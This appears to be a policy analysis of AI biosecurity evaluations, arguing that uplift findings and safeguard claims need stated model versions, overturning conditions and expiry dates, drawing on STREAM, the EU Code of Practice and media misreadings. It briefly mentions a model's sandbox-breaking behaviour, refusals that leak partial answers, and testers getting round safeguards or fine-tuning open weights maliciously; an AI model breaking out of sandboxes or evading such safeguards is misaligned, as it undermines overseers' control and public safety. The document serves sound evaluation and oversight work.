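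Companies can change safeguards without changing the model. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests. They still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

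A filter can block fewer requests without giving weaker protection. If 95 of every 100 blocked requests were harmless, a better filter could let 85 of the harmless ones through and still stop the 5 dangerous ones. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but only a test of the new filter can confirm this. Tests of the old filter stopped applying to the product when Anthropic replaced it. A conclusion about a product should therefore give the versions of both the model and its safeguards.

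A developer's judgement about a threshold doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic judged both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to be above CB-1 and below CB-2. It gave Opus 5.5 broader protections, which also restrict biology research that has both beneficial and harmful uses, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower set it had used for Opus 5. Varying the safeguards in this way is sensible when a model is close to a threshold, and it gives readers some of the information that "not reached" alone leaves out.

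### An outside assessment of GPT-5.5

Developers choose which tests to publish and benefit from a favourable verdict, so an independent assessment before release is a useful check. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. It ran the benchmarks described earlier, and three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models.

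The scientists found the models scientifically impressive. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew of. On dangerous topics, the models usually stayed general and withheld practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits uplift for novices, but that the answers may still help experienced people, who can do more with high-level direction. A single verdict on a threshold would not have distinguished between these two groups.

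SecureBio tested the models with OpenAI's external filter off but with the refusals OpenAI had trained into them still in place, so it was testing neither the bare model nor the finished product. On a set of protein design tasks, the newer version refused so often that its ability was hard to judge. Some of its refusals contained part of the answer, so evaluators who count every refusal as a success for safety will overestimate how well the model is protected.

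SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without the filter. On a test of 542 requests, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful ones than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on. Because of this difference in filters, SecureBio concluded that the comparison could not show how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once it was on sale. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the protections, and it left that question open. It did not claim that the model was above or below OpenAI's threshold.

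Naming an outside tester in a release is informative only if readers know what the tester examined. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators. The METR findings Anthropic cites in its summary of the model concern AI research and do not support the verdict on biology.

### Open weights and a conclusion nobody can withdraw

Safeguards matter much less when anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users can change the model and run it without the developer's filters. When OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it therefore needed a judgement that would still hold if someone with bad intentions trained the models further.

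Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) produced and tested such a version at OpenAI for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This took far more elicitation effort than giving participants a chat window and some training. They found that the altered model performed worse on biology than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other developers' open-weight models, but would not substantially advance them. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

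The first conclusion depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. When OpenAI released o3, it had described its models as on the cusp of High, so there may have been little room for error. If o3 was above the threshold, scoring lower than o3 does not show that gpt-oss was below it. The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI's effort was close to the worst case. That was a fair assumption in August 2025, given the company's resources, but outsiders have since been able to use later improvements in tools and training methods.

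The second conclusion depends on which rival models existed. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Kimi K2 had come out only the month before. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in the spring, the same scores would have been compared with those of weaker models and might have looked like a substantial advance. The finding describes how much difference the release made at the time, and is little guide to how dangerous the model is.

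Another problem with judging releases by that difference is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution marginal, but after ten releases the best freely available model scores 30 points higher. The scores would eventually cross a fixed threshold, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have used both comparisons.

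The passage of time also affects the two conclusions differently. As stronger open-weight models appear, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could get elsewhere, which strengthens the conclusion based on comparing it with rivals. But the claim that it is below High becomes less secure, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a fixed set of weights.

If that claim fails, OpenAI can do very little about it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters, limit who has access, or shut the model down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Mythos and Fable over safety concerns. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters against more cybersecurity tasks. Nobody could do the same with gpt-oss, because people already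 have copies on their own machines. A later retest could warn governments and laboratories, but it could not undo the release. The model therefore has to be far enough below the threshold at release to allow for years of better tools and training.

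## Proposals for writing conditions and expiry into a conclusion

Evaluators can attach three kinds of conditions to a conclusion to help readers use it correctly. Disclosed conditions record how they did the work, such as which model they tested. Overturning conditions name findings that would make the conclusion false or leave it unsupported. Expiry conditions give a date or event after which nobody should rely on the conclusion until someone rechecks it. For the mid-2025 laboratory trial, a disclosed condition is that participants had four hours of training in LLM use. An overturning condition might be a finding that many people in the internet group had secretly used chatbots, and an expiry condition might be the release of a model that reliably chooses the right DNA.

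Most existing proposals deal mainly with disclosure, which is the easiest part because evaluators already know what they did. To write the conditions under which a conclusion would be overturned or expire, they have to commit to what would change their minds, and a company that has just released a model has little reason to volunteer that.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. A developer's report earns partial credit on a criterion if it includes the stated minimum of information, and full credit if it adds all or most of the further details. Five criteria directly concern how widely and how long a conclusion holds.

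| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, and whether any matches the released one | If none does, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, such as prompting and tools | The methods in detail, including limits on time and text length |
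| Overturning evidence | Results that would have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether the evaluators registered this reading in advance |
| Forecast | How performance might improve in the next 3–6 months, and also in 12–24 months for a model with open weights | The reasons, and a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family will reach an important threshold |

The forecast comes closest to an expiry condition. In STREAM's invented example, a developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the tested performance on most tasks within three to four months of release, and this gain would probably raise the model's risk rating. A reader would know to stop relying on the lower rating after about three months. McCaslin and colleagues ask for forecasts because people very often find ways to improve a model's performance after release.

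STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion. A developer can earn full credit for reporting what evidence would overturn its conclusion while stating that it registered nothing in advance. The standard is a proposal, which developers are free to ignore, and its first version offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

### Three model reports compared with the standard

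Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. At least one report met each of 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for some evaluation, and eight of those were met in full by a report. No report met any of the other seven. The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and specific conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

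One of their cases shows that disclosing a condition may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed that it had tested o3 on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct choice. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, which looked like no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model has to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. Readers needed to know which format OpenAI had used and how it could affect the result.

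Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Even so, it changes the impression of Gemini from somewhat better than the last model to about as good as an expert on these tests.

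The developers had partly specified what would overturn their conclusions. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets internal thresholds that indicate when a model may have become dangerous, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Neither developer stated in its report how the results would combine to produce a different verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers register an indicative set of results that would change the verdict, which they could still depart from with an explanation.

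The comparison is weak evidence about current practice, because it covers only three reports, all more than a year old. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers probably reported less. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over the years.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A list of the assumptions behind a safety claim could tell an attacker which barriers matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses this problem. The Forum is an industry body for developers of leading AI models, and its brief sorts information into three tiers:

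| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public | Models tested, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Details of elicitation, fully specified threat models, detailed methods of uplift studies |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Most of the conditions needed for a usable conclusion fall in the public tier, but elicitation details don't. The Forum acknowledges that many experts would publish them too, and says developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation. STREAM allows a similar compromise, in which a developer withholds dangerous details from the public but shows them to an independent party, who confirms in the report that the details support the claim.

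Revealing barriers is a concern mainly when the details are specific. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from "participants had four hours of training", but a reader needs it to interpret the result. Evaluators can also safely report that "many participants chose the wrong DNA" if they don't say which DNA would have been right. If evaluators find a little-known barrier, they should withhold it and have someone independent confirm that they checked it.

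The tiers also bias the public record. The tier for some items depends on the result, so a developer might name a model that seems harmless but withhold the name of one that turned out to be dangerous. Some experts also argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. Each rule is sensible for security, but together they mean that the public sees reassuring results in more detail than alarming ones, which is a reason not to treat the published studies as a fair sample. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were not expected to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons.

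### Conditions for studies with people

Paskov and colleagues also offer the most direct advice on uplift studies. They draw nine challenges and nine possible solutions from their interviews, and rate how specific each challenge is to LLMs. Only one challenge, keeping the model the same throughout a study, gets the highest rating.

One suggestion is to test versioned snapshots, which are frozen copies of a model. With snapshots, the Active Site result would have described a fixed but slightly older set of models. Snapshots would also keep older models available for newer tests. Other suggestions are shared task libraries, common conventions for the comparison arm, and ways to even out participants' experience with AI. These suggestions come from researchers, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so developers may not accept them.

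*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that each study state what further evidence would extend its findings to other people, tasks, settings or AI systems. This is different from evidence that would overturn the findings. For example, the laboratory result for novices would extend to trained biologists if they also gained little from mid-2025 models, but it would still hold for novices if the biologists gained a great deal.

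A study's conditions also need to be included when other people summarise it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table comparing uplift studies, with columns for sample size, design and models, but none for elicitation or safeguards. The table gives the finding of a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with eight people as "No evidence of uplift". If the eight were split evenly, an exact test could have found a significant benefit only if everybody with the model had succeeded and everybody without it had failed. The table includes the sample size, but readers have to work out what it implies. Authors can reduce the risk that readers miss such limits by putting the upper limit and the main conditions in the sentence that others are most likely to copy.

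### Saying in advance what would change the verdict

STREAM's invented report gives an example of a condition that would overturn a conclusion. Before any tests, the developer tells the British and American government AI testing institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five signs appear. The signs are scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, testers bypassing the safeguards in at least 40 percent of attempts, a major increase in threat in four or more internal scenarios, and a majority of an expert panel calling for stronger protections.

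Fixing the rule beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the rule can still be poor. Under this rule, a 30-point uplift would count as a single sign and would not raise the rating by itself. With an uplift that large, nearly a third of novices could do something dangerous that they couldn't do without the model, which seems enough to raise the rating. Outsiders can criticize the rule this way only if the developer publishes it.

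The EU has gone further than any of these voluntary standards. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, before they put a model on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amount to overturning conditions.

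The chapter also commits developers to keeping the report up to date. They monitor the model after release, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. This monitoring can include collecting incident reports, paying people to find flaws and watching public forums for signs of misuse. Developers must also judge risk with a safety margin for later improvements in capability, tests that understated the model's ability, and people getting round the safeguards. If a developer can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to act before going ahead.

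These provisions serve most of the purposes of an expiry condition, but they have two weaknesses. The reports go to the AI Office, so a journalist or biosecurity researcher may never see the conditions. The developer also decides which conditions are foreseeable. To be useful, a condition has to specify a test and a result, but a vague one such as "a significant change in capabilities" might satisfy the text without making clear when to act.

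artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the legal position. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission to begin a year later. Following the Code is optional, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, gives developers a model text with a section on updating reports. In the United States, Paskov and colleagues note, New York and California have passed laws that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

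### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. McCaslin and colleagues describe it as linking each essential piece of evidence to a series of claims, and those claims to a conclusion about safety. Researchers have proposed basing policy decisions on safety cases, which McCaslin and colleagues consider much more detailed than a model report needs to be.

For example, a developer might argue that it can safely release a model without extra protections because three claims are true:

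1. Novices with the model succeed little more often than novices with the internet.
2. Attackers would not get much more from the model than the trial's participants did.
3. New tools will not make the model much more useful before the next review.

Each claim has possible defeaters, which are findings that would undermine it. Hidden chatbot use in the internet group would defeat the first, a trial in which practised users did far better would defeat the second, and a tool that corrected the model's usual mistakes would defeat the third. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73 percent. A developer who is confident in each claim may therefore have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion.

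Stating the claims separately also shows which one to revise when new evidence arrives. For instance, SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the laboratory trial undermined the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle, but not the measured result. Someone who had merged the two into "LLMs don't help novices" would not have known which claim to revise.

A safety case can still omit an important defeater. The developer usually knows the system best but also benefits from a favourable conclusion, so outside reviewers should be able to add their own defeaters and ask for the evidence against them.

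### The laboratory trial as a table of assumptions

The same approach works for a single study. The table below lists assumptions behind the mid-2025 laboratory result and behind common uses of it. Its format combines STREAM's idea of evidence that would overturn a conclusion with the EU requirement to state when a justification would fail, though neither prescribes such a table.

| Assumption | Overturning evidence | Check | Present status |
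|---|---|---|---|
| The internet group had almost no help from AI | Logs that reveal widespread use | Repeat the analysis without those who used AI | Holds: four of 76 reported occasional use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion |
| The trial rules out a doubling of the success rate | The upper limit of the estimate is above 2 | Read the confidence interval | Fails: the limit is 2.62 |
| Four hours of training brings out most of what the models offer | Practised users do much better | Add a group with weeks of practice | Untested |
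| Participants had workable designs and failed at the bench | Notebooks that show unworkable designs | Recount from the notebooks | Contradicted for molecular cloning |
| Newer models give similar advice | Newer models correct the old mistakes | Give them the problems that participants faced | Contradicted for several important mistakes |
| Novices stand for everyone of concern | Trained biologists gain much more | Run a laboratory trial with experts | Untested |
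| Users must do the bench work themselves | Novices succeed by handing it to staff or an automated laboratory | Run a trial that allows this | Untested |

None of this evidence refutes what the trial measured. The contradicted assumptions concern the step from mid-2025 models to later ones, so the finding has expired as a guide to current models. The untested assumptions are where a new trial would be most informative. A conclusion that already names the models, the training and the upper limit could add:

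> Applying the upper limit of 2.62 to practised users, experts or models released after August 2025 requires a new check. A larger trial that finds a greater effect under the same conditions would refute the limit.

One objection is that such lists could go on indefinitely, since the trial also took place in one city, in one summer, with a particular brand of equipment. A workable rule is to include an assumption only if it could plausibly fail and its failure would change somebody's decision. Experience with LLMs meets both conditions, and the brand of equipment almost certainly doesn't. The text can also be short. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and their reporting template fits on three pages.

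Another objection is that a conclusion with conditions never settles anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* holds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so for them this would not be a serious fault. But developers need such an answer at every release to choose which protections to apply. A conditional conclusion can settle that choice for a limited period by allowing the release now and stating which result would require stronger protections. No conclusion drawn from a test of today's models, conditional or not, can settle it for later ones.

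A more serious risk is that authors will write conditions that nothing could ever meet. "This finding would be overturned if a novice built a weapon with the model" is a valid condition, but by then the warning would be too late. Researchers must be able to check the condition safely, beforehand and at a reasonable cost, and somebody must be responsible for doing so. Under the EU Code the developer is responsible, but for an academic trial often nobody is once the team has published and moved on.

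### Dates, events and the shorter life of negative findings

An expiry condition can name a date or an event. If someone reviews a finding every six months, a change that undermines it goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at most. An event such as the release of a more capable model can trigger a review immediately, but only if someone has listed that event and is watching for it.

People gradually get better at using LLMs, and small improvements in tools add up, without any single event that would trigger a review. Rechecking a finding on a fixed date catches these changes. But if a finding is marked only "valid until December", readers may still use it in October even if a much stronger model came out in July. The best rule is to recheck at the date or the event, whichever comes first. STREAM's forecasts and the EU's updating duty each supply part of this rule. This report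 combines them for individual findings, which is not an established practice.

The event should be specific and easy to detect. An example is "a new model chooses the right DNA and method in nine of ten runs on the trial's own problems", which evaluators can check in days. With a vaguer event, such as "models become significantly more capable", people could argue about whether it had happened. The nine-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, but setting one in advance is better than debating the question after each release.

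Negative findings usually need earlier expiry dates than positive ones. One success is enough to show that novices can do a task with a certain model, and that finding remains true as long as people can use the model in the same way. Better models and tools only add to what novices can do. A finding that novices cannot do the task could become false with any new model, new tool or additional month of practice.

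A positive finding can still lapse if the developer withdraws the model or adds effective filters, or if the comparison arm improves. A negative finding may last for years if it depends on something that better advice cannot supply, such as a material that sellers control tightly. Authors should therefore state why novices failed, as far as they know, because a finding that resulted from bad advice could expire with the next model.

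### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's authors, proposes a regular testing schedule in a post for METR. Developers would continue to run quick benchmark tests on each model, while separate teams would run in-depth trials, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, to check whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. Running an in-depth trial for every release would be impractical, because developers launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants would join as new models came out.

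The schedule assumes that developers can largely reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model running on the company's own computers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti says the assumption fails when nobody can undo a release, when the stakes are too high to accept between trials, or when the gaps between trials are too long. It fails most clearly for open-weight models.

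Analyzing results faster might help as much as running trials more often. The 2025 trial ended in late August, and its results appeared the following February. If results from twice-yearly trials took as long to publish, the newest available result would always describe models about 6 to 12 months old.

Cost is a weaker objection to trials than it first seems. Righetti puts the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He considers skilled staff scarcer than money. But the 2025 trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably. A trial with the 880 participants needed to do so would cost about $11 million at the same average of about $12,400 per person. The actual cost should be lower because most of a trial's costs are fixed, but it would still be several times that of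 the 2025 trial.

### What a larger uplift would imply

An overturning condition is more useful if readers know how much it matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about how much such conditions matter. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the respondents' estimates of the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with "major" meaning at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

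| Information given to the forecasters | Median estimate of the chance |
|---|---|
| Before the 2025 trial's results | 0.3% |
| After the results | 0.2% |
| If a 2026 repeat found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without | 0.7% |

The forecasters took the 2025 result as mildly reassuring. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. They treated a fivefold uplift as a reason for only roughly doubling their original estimate, because many things besides laboratory skill determine whether an outbreak happens. For an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage, an extra 0.4 percentage points of probability adds $4 billion to the expected loss. If the forecasters are even roughly right, a trial costing a few million dollars is worth running as long as its result would change what developers and governments do.

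These estimates may be wrong by a wide margin. In the first survey, the middle half of them ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The same forecasters had overestimated how much LLMs would help in the trial, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had been furthest off. Parry and colleagues found that opinions converged after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers, but this convergence does not show that the estimates are correct.

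The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was that 7 percent of the LLM group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. A repeat of the original size would detect a difference between success rates of 25 and 5 percent about nine times in ten. If the internet group stayed at 6.6 percent and the LLM group reached 11, the same trial would find a significant difference less than one time in five. Twice-yearly trials of that size would therefore be good at detecting a sudden jump, but to detect a slow rise, researchers would have to combine several trials or recruit far more people.

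Forecasts like these could help a developer choose an overturning condition. The developer might commit to stronger protections if a repeat trial found 25 percent success compared with 5 percent, and explain that forecasters associate this result with about twice the risk. Someone would still have to decide whether to act when the risk doubles or at some other level. The protections would also have to be ready before the trial's results came out, because Righetti points out that the recent filters against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

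## How reviewers, journalists and policymakers have read the results

Most people probably learn about an evaluation from a press release, a news article or a footnote, any of which can omit the conditions on its result. The selected cases below show which conditions get lost and where, but not how common misreading is.

### From RAND's report to a press-release sentence

Mouton and colleagues gave the date of their planning exercise in their report. In January 2024, RAND announced the result in a press release and a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The news site DailyAI reproduced the release's headline, and Walsh quoted a sentence from the release in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

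| Text | Wording | Difference from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Report, description of the study | "existing LLMs (as of summer 2023)" | None |
| Report, key findings | "LLMs do not substantially increase the risks associated with biological weapon attack planning" | No date |
| Newsletter | "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack" | Planning an attack has become an attack |
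| Release, headline | "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack" | Two LLMs have become AI in general, and planning has become an attack |
| Release, sentence quoted by Walsh | "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" | No date, and planning has become an attack |

One of the report's own key findings had already omitted the date. In its newsletter, RAND then dropped the word "substantially" and wrote that existing LLMs "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". This claim went further than the exercise's results, which showed no statistically significant difference but were compatible with LLMs improving the plans by up to 0.8 points on the nine-point scale.

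Walsh objected to RAND's release because the exercise tested only whether people could write a plan. He made the same objection to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". OpenAI named the model but described looking up information as creating a threat. Walsh's quotation may be unfair to RAND about the period its claim covered. He quotes the release from "large language models" onward, but its headline begins with "Current", so RAND may have limited the claim to current models in words he left out.

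"Current" is a poor way to date a finding because its meaning depends on when someone reads it. A person who finds the headline in 2026 may well think it describes 2026 models. "Contemporary" has the same problem in the title of Brent and McKelvey's December 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. The two RAND titles seem to contradict each other only because neither gives a year.

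Walsh's article shows that a careful critic can also leave out the conditions on a result. He writes that without OpenAI's statistical correction "the results would have been statistically significant", but OpenAI made that claim, in a footnote, only about total accuracy. He also describes RAND's highest-scoring team as adept at reading the academic literature on language models, when the literature was on gain-of-function research. This error makes it seem that knowledge of LLMs raised the team's score, an explanation Mouton and colleagues had rejected.

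DailyAI kept the word "current" and quoted Mouton's warning that future LLMs might be able to help. But it also said that "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", although RAND never disclosed whether ChatGPT was one of its two models. DailyAI added that the study confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had asked whether a person with a chatbot's instructions would know how to do "the hard lab work". LeCun may be right, but the study could not confirm his view because nobody in RAND's exercise did any laboratory work.

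### A US government report on open models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had asked for advice on whether the government should restrict models that anyone can download. The *Public Safety* chapter cites Mouton and colleagues in five footnotes, but its text does not mention that they tested 2023 models or that they tested only attack planning.

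| Claim in the chapter | Cites RAND? | Relation to RAND's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Modified open models are hard to monitor | Yes | Not tested |
| LLMs can supply dual-use information and act as chemistry experts and lab assistants, and further training of open models may add to the risk | Yes | Only the supply of information overlaps |
| It is unclear how much open models add to closed models and search engines | Yes | Consistent with it |
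| No current model offers uplift over the internet | No | Much broader |
| Earlier evaluations may not cover all models | Yes | Accurate |
| Making a weapon also takes physical work, expertise and equipment | Yes | Not tested |

The "not tested" entries are not necessarily errors, because a footnote can cite a report's background discussion as well as its results. They could still mislead a reader who assumes that the RAND experiment produced evidence for each claim. Other uses were accurate. NTIA, for example, wrote that earlier evaluations might not cover every model, a limit that RAND's press-release headline left out.

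The serious problem is that NTIA cited no uplift study for its claim that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. In context, "these tasks" means helping malicious people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The footnote to the sentence instead gives a counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

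The published experiments could not have supported the sentence. RAND and OpenAI had tested biology only, with three or so models from 2023, and OpenAI had concluded that one of them might help experts find information. "Current" in July 2024 also included GPT-4o, which Los Alamos National Laboratory was only beginning to assess that month. A version that fits the evidence would be:

> Two experiments with 2023 LLMs found no statistically significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological attack or in finding information for one. OpenAI's result depends on a disputed statistical correction.

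NTIA was much more careful in its overall conclusion. It found that "at the time of this Report" the evidence was not enough to settle whether restrictions were warranted, or to show that they would never be appropriate. It warned that the report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. It also recognized that waiting for evidence has a weakness, since proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model. The report therefore limits its policy conclusion to the evidence available at the time but makes a factual claim about uplift without that limit, and anyone looking for a short quotation about uplift will find the unqualified claim.

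The advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote that NTIA had found "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions" on the availability of model weights. This is accurate but leaves out NTIA's finding that the evidence was also too weak to rule out restrictions later. Public Knowledge did report the recommendation to keep monitoring the risks, so its readers could still tell that the question was open.

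### A literature review that outran its evidence

Academic reviewers face the same difficulty when they combine several studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, covers the possible dangers of LLMs that help people find information and plan, and of specialised AI tools that help them design new biological material. It describes the existing studies as nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. It concludes that the available literature suggests current LLMs and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk".

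These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because if the studies are too weak to measure the danger, they are also too weak to show that it is absent. The review could have supported only the narrower statement that nobody had yet demonstrated an immediate risk. It also applied its conclusion to "current" models, although the main public experiments on planning and information gathering had used models from 2023. The review does leave the question open, calling for better ways to understand how future models could increase the risk.

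### Coverage of a trial with its date in the title

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial, so anyone who cites the paper in full repeats the date. *From Protocol to Pipette*, an academic blog post, did this by using the paper's title as a heading. Mouton and colleagues had put their date, "summer 2023", in a sentence on an inside page, where it is easier to omit when citing the paper.

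Active Site's summary opens its main finding with "As of mid-2025" and limits the null result to "our most demanding measurement", success at all three core tasks. It then says that this gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and describes the signs of a modest benefit. A general reader learns which models and outcome the null result covers and roughly what size of effect it is evidence against, but not what "large" means.

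In a May 2026 feature, Hindustan Times wrote that "AI models provided no significant uplift", without dating the result. It noted near the end of the article that four new leading models with better biological abilities had appeared in the six months before the results came out. The full feature gives an accurate picture, but the sentence is misleading when quoted alone. The word "significant" adds to the problem, because in ordinary English "no significant uplift" means that the uplift was unimportant, not that a statistical test failed to detect it.

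The feature also presented a secondary null result as a finding of no difference. It said that people who relied heavily on their chatbots "performed no better" than people who used them sparingly, although the trial's cell culture data were compatible with a substantial benefit from heavier use.

The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* reports the trial's most favourable result and omits the comparison arm. In that arm, the internet group, 55 percent succeeded at cell culture, so most of the 69 percent would probably have succeeded without an LLM. The article does give the trial's dates, June to August 2025, but dates alone do not make a claim safe to repeat.

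### Lasting barrier or weak models

Some commentators conclude from the null laboratory result that hands-on skill is the lasting barrier, so better models will not change much. Others conclude that the 2025 models were not yet good enough and that better ones might make a difference. The result could remain a reasonable guide for years if the first view is right, but if the second is right, it began to go out of date with the next models.

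*From Protocol to Pipette* describes AI as removing cognitive obstacles faster than physical ones, which suggests that hands-on skill remains a barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The feature adds that textbooks alone cannot teach someone to know why an experiment failed.

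Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, gave the newspaper evidence for the other explanation. He said the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". He added that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect genetic sequences. SecureBio and RAND's later count from the laboratory notebooks supports him for molecular cloning, where more LLM users failed with an unworkable design than with a workable one. Active Site also reports that LLMs seemed to help with tasks involving tacit knowledge, which counts somewhat against the view that AI cannot supply such knowledge.

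Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, offered a third explanation that connects the two. She told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Her argument depends on how often the advice is bad. Suppose a task requires 20 correct pieces of advice, the user cannot detect any errors, and errors occur independently. About 12 percent of users would get a fully correct set if 10 percent of answers were wrong, rising to about 67 percent if only 2 percent were wrong. More accurate models could therefore help more people, even if those people still can't judge the advice.

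The evidence suggests that weak models explain much of the failure at cloning, but it does not settle whether they explain the result of the whole trial. Many people with workable designs also failed, and they may have lacked manual skill, judgement or time. According to Hindustan Times, Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. If similar novices clearly succeeded more often in that trial, this would support the idea that the 2025 models were the problem. Another null result would support the idea that hands-on difficulties were the problem only if the new trial were large enough to detect a moderate benefit, which the old one was not.

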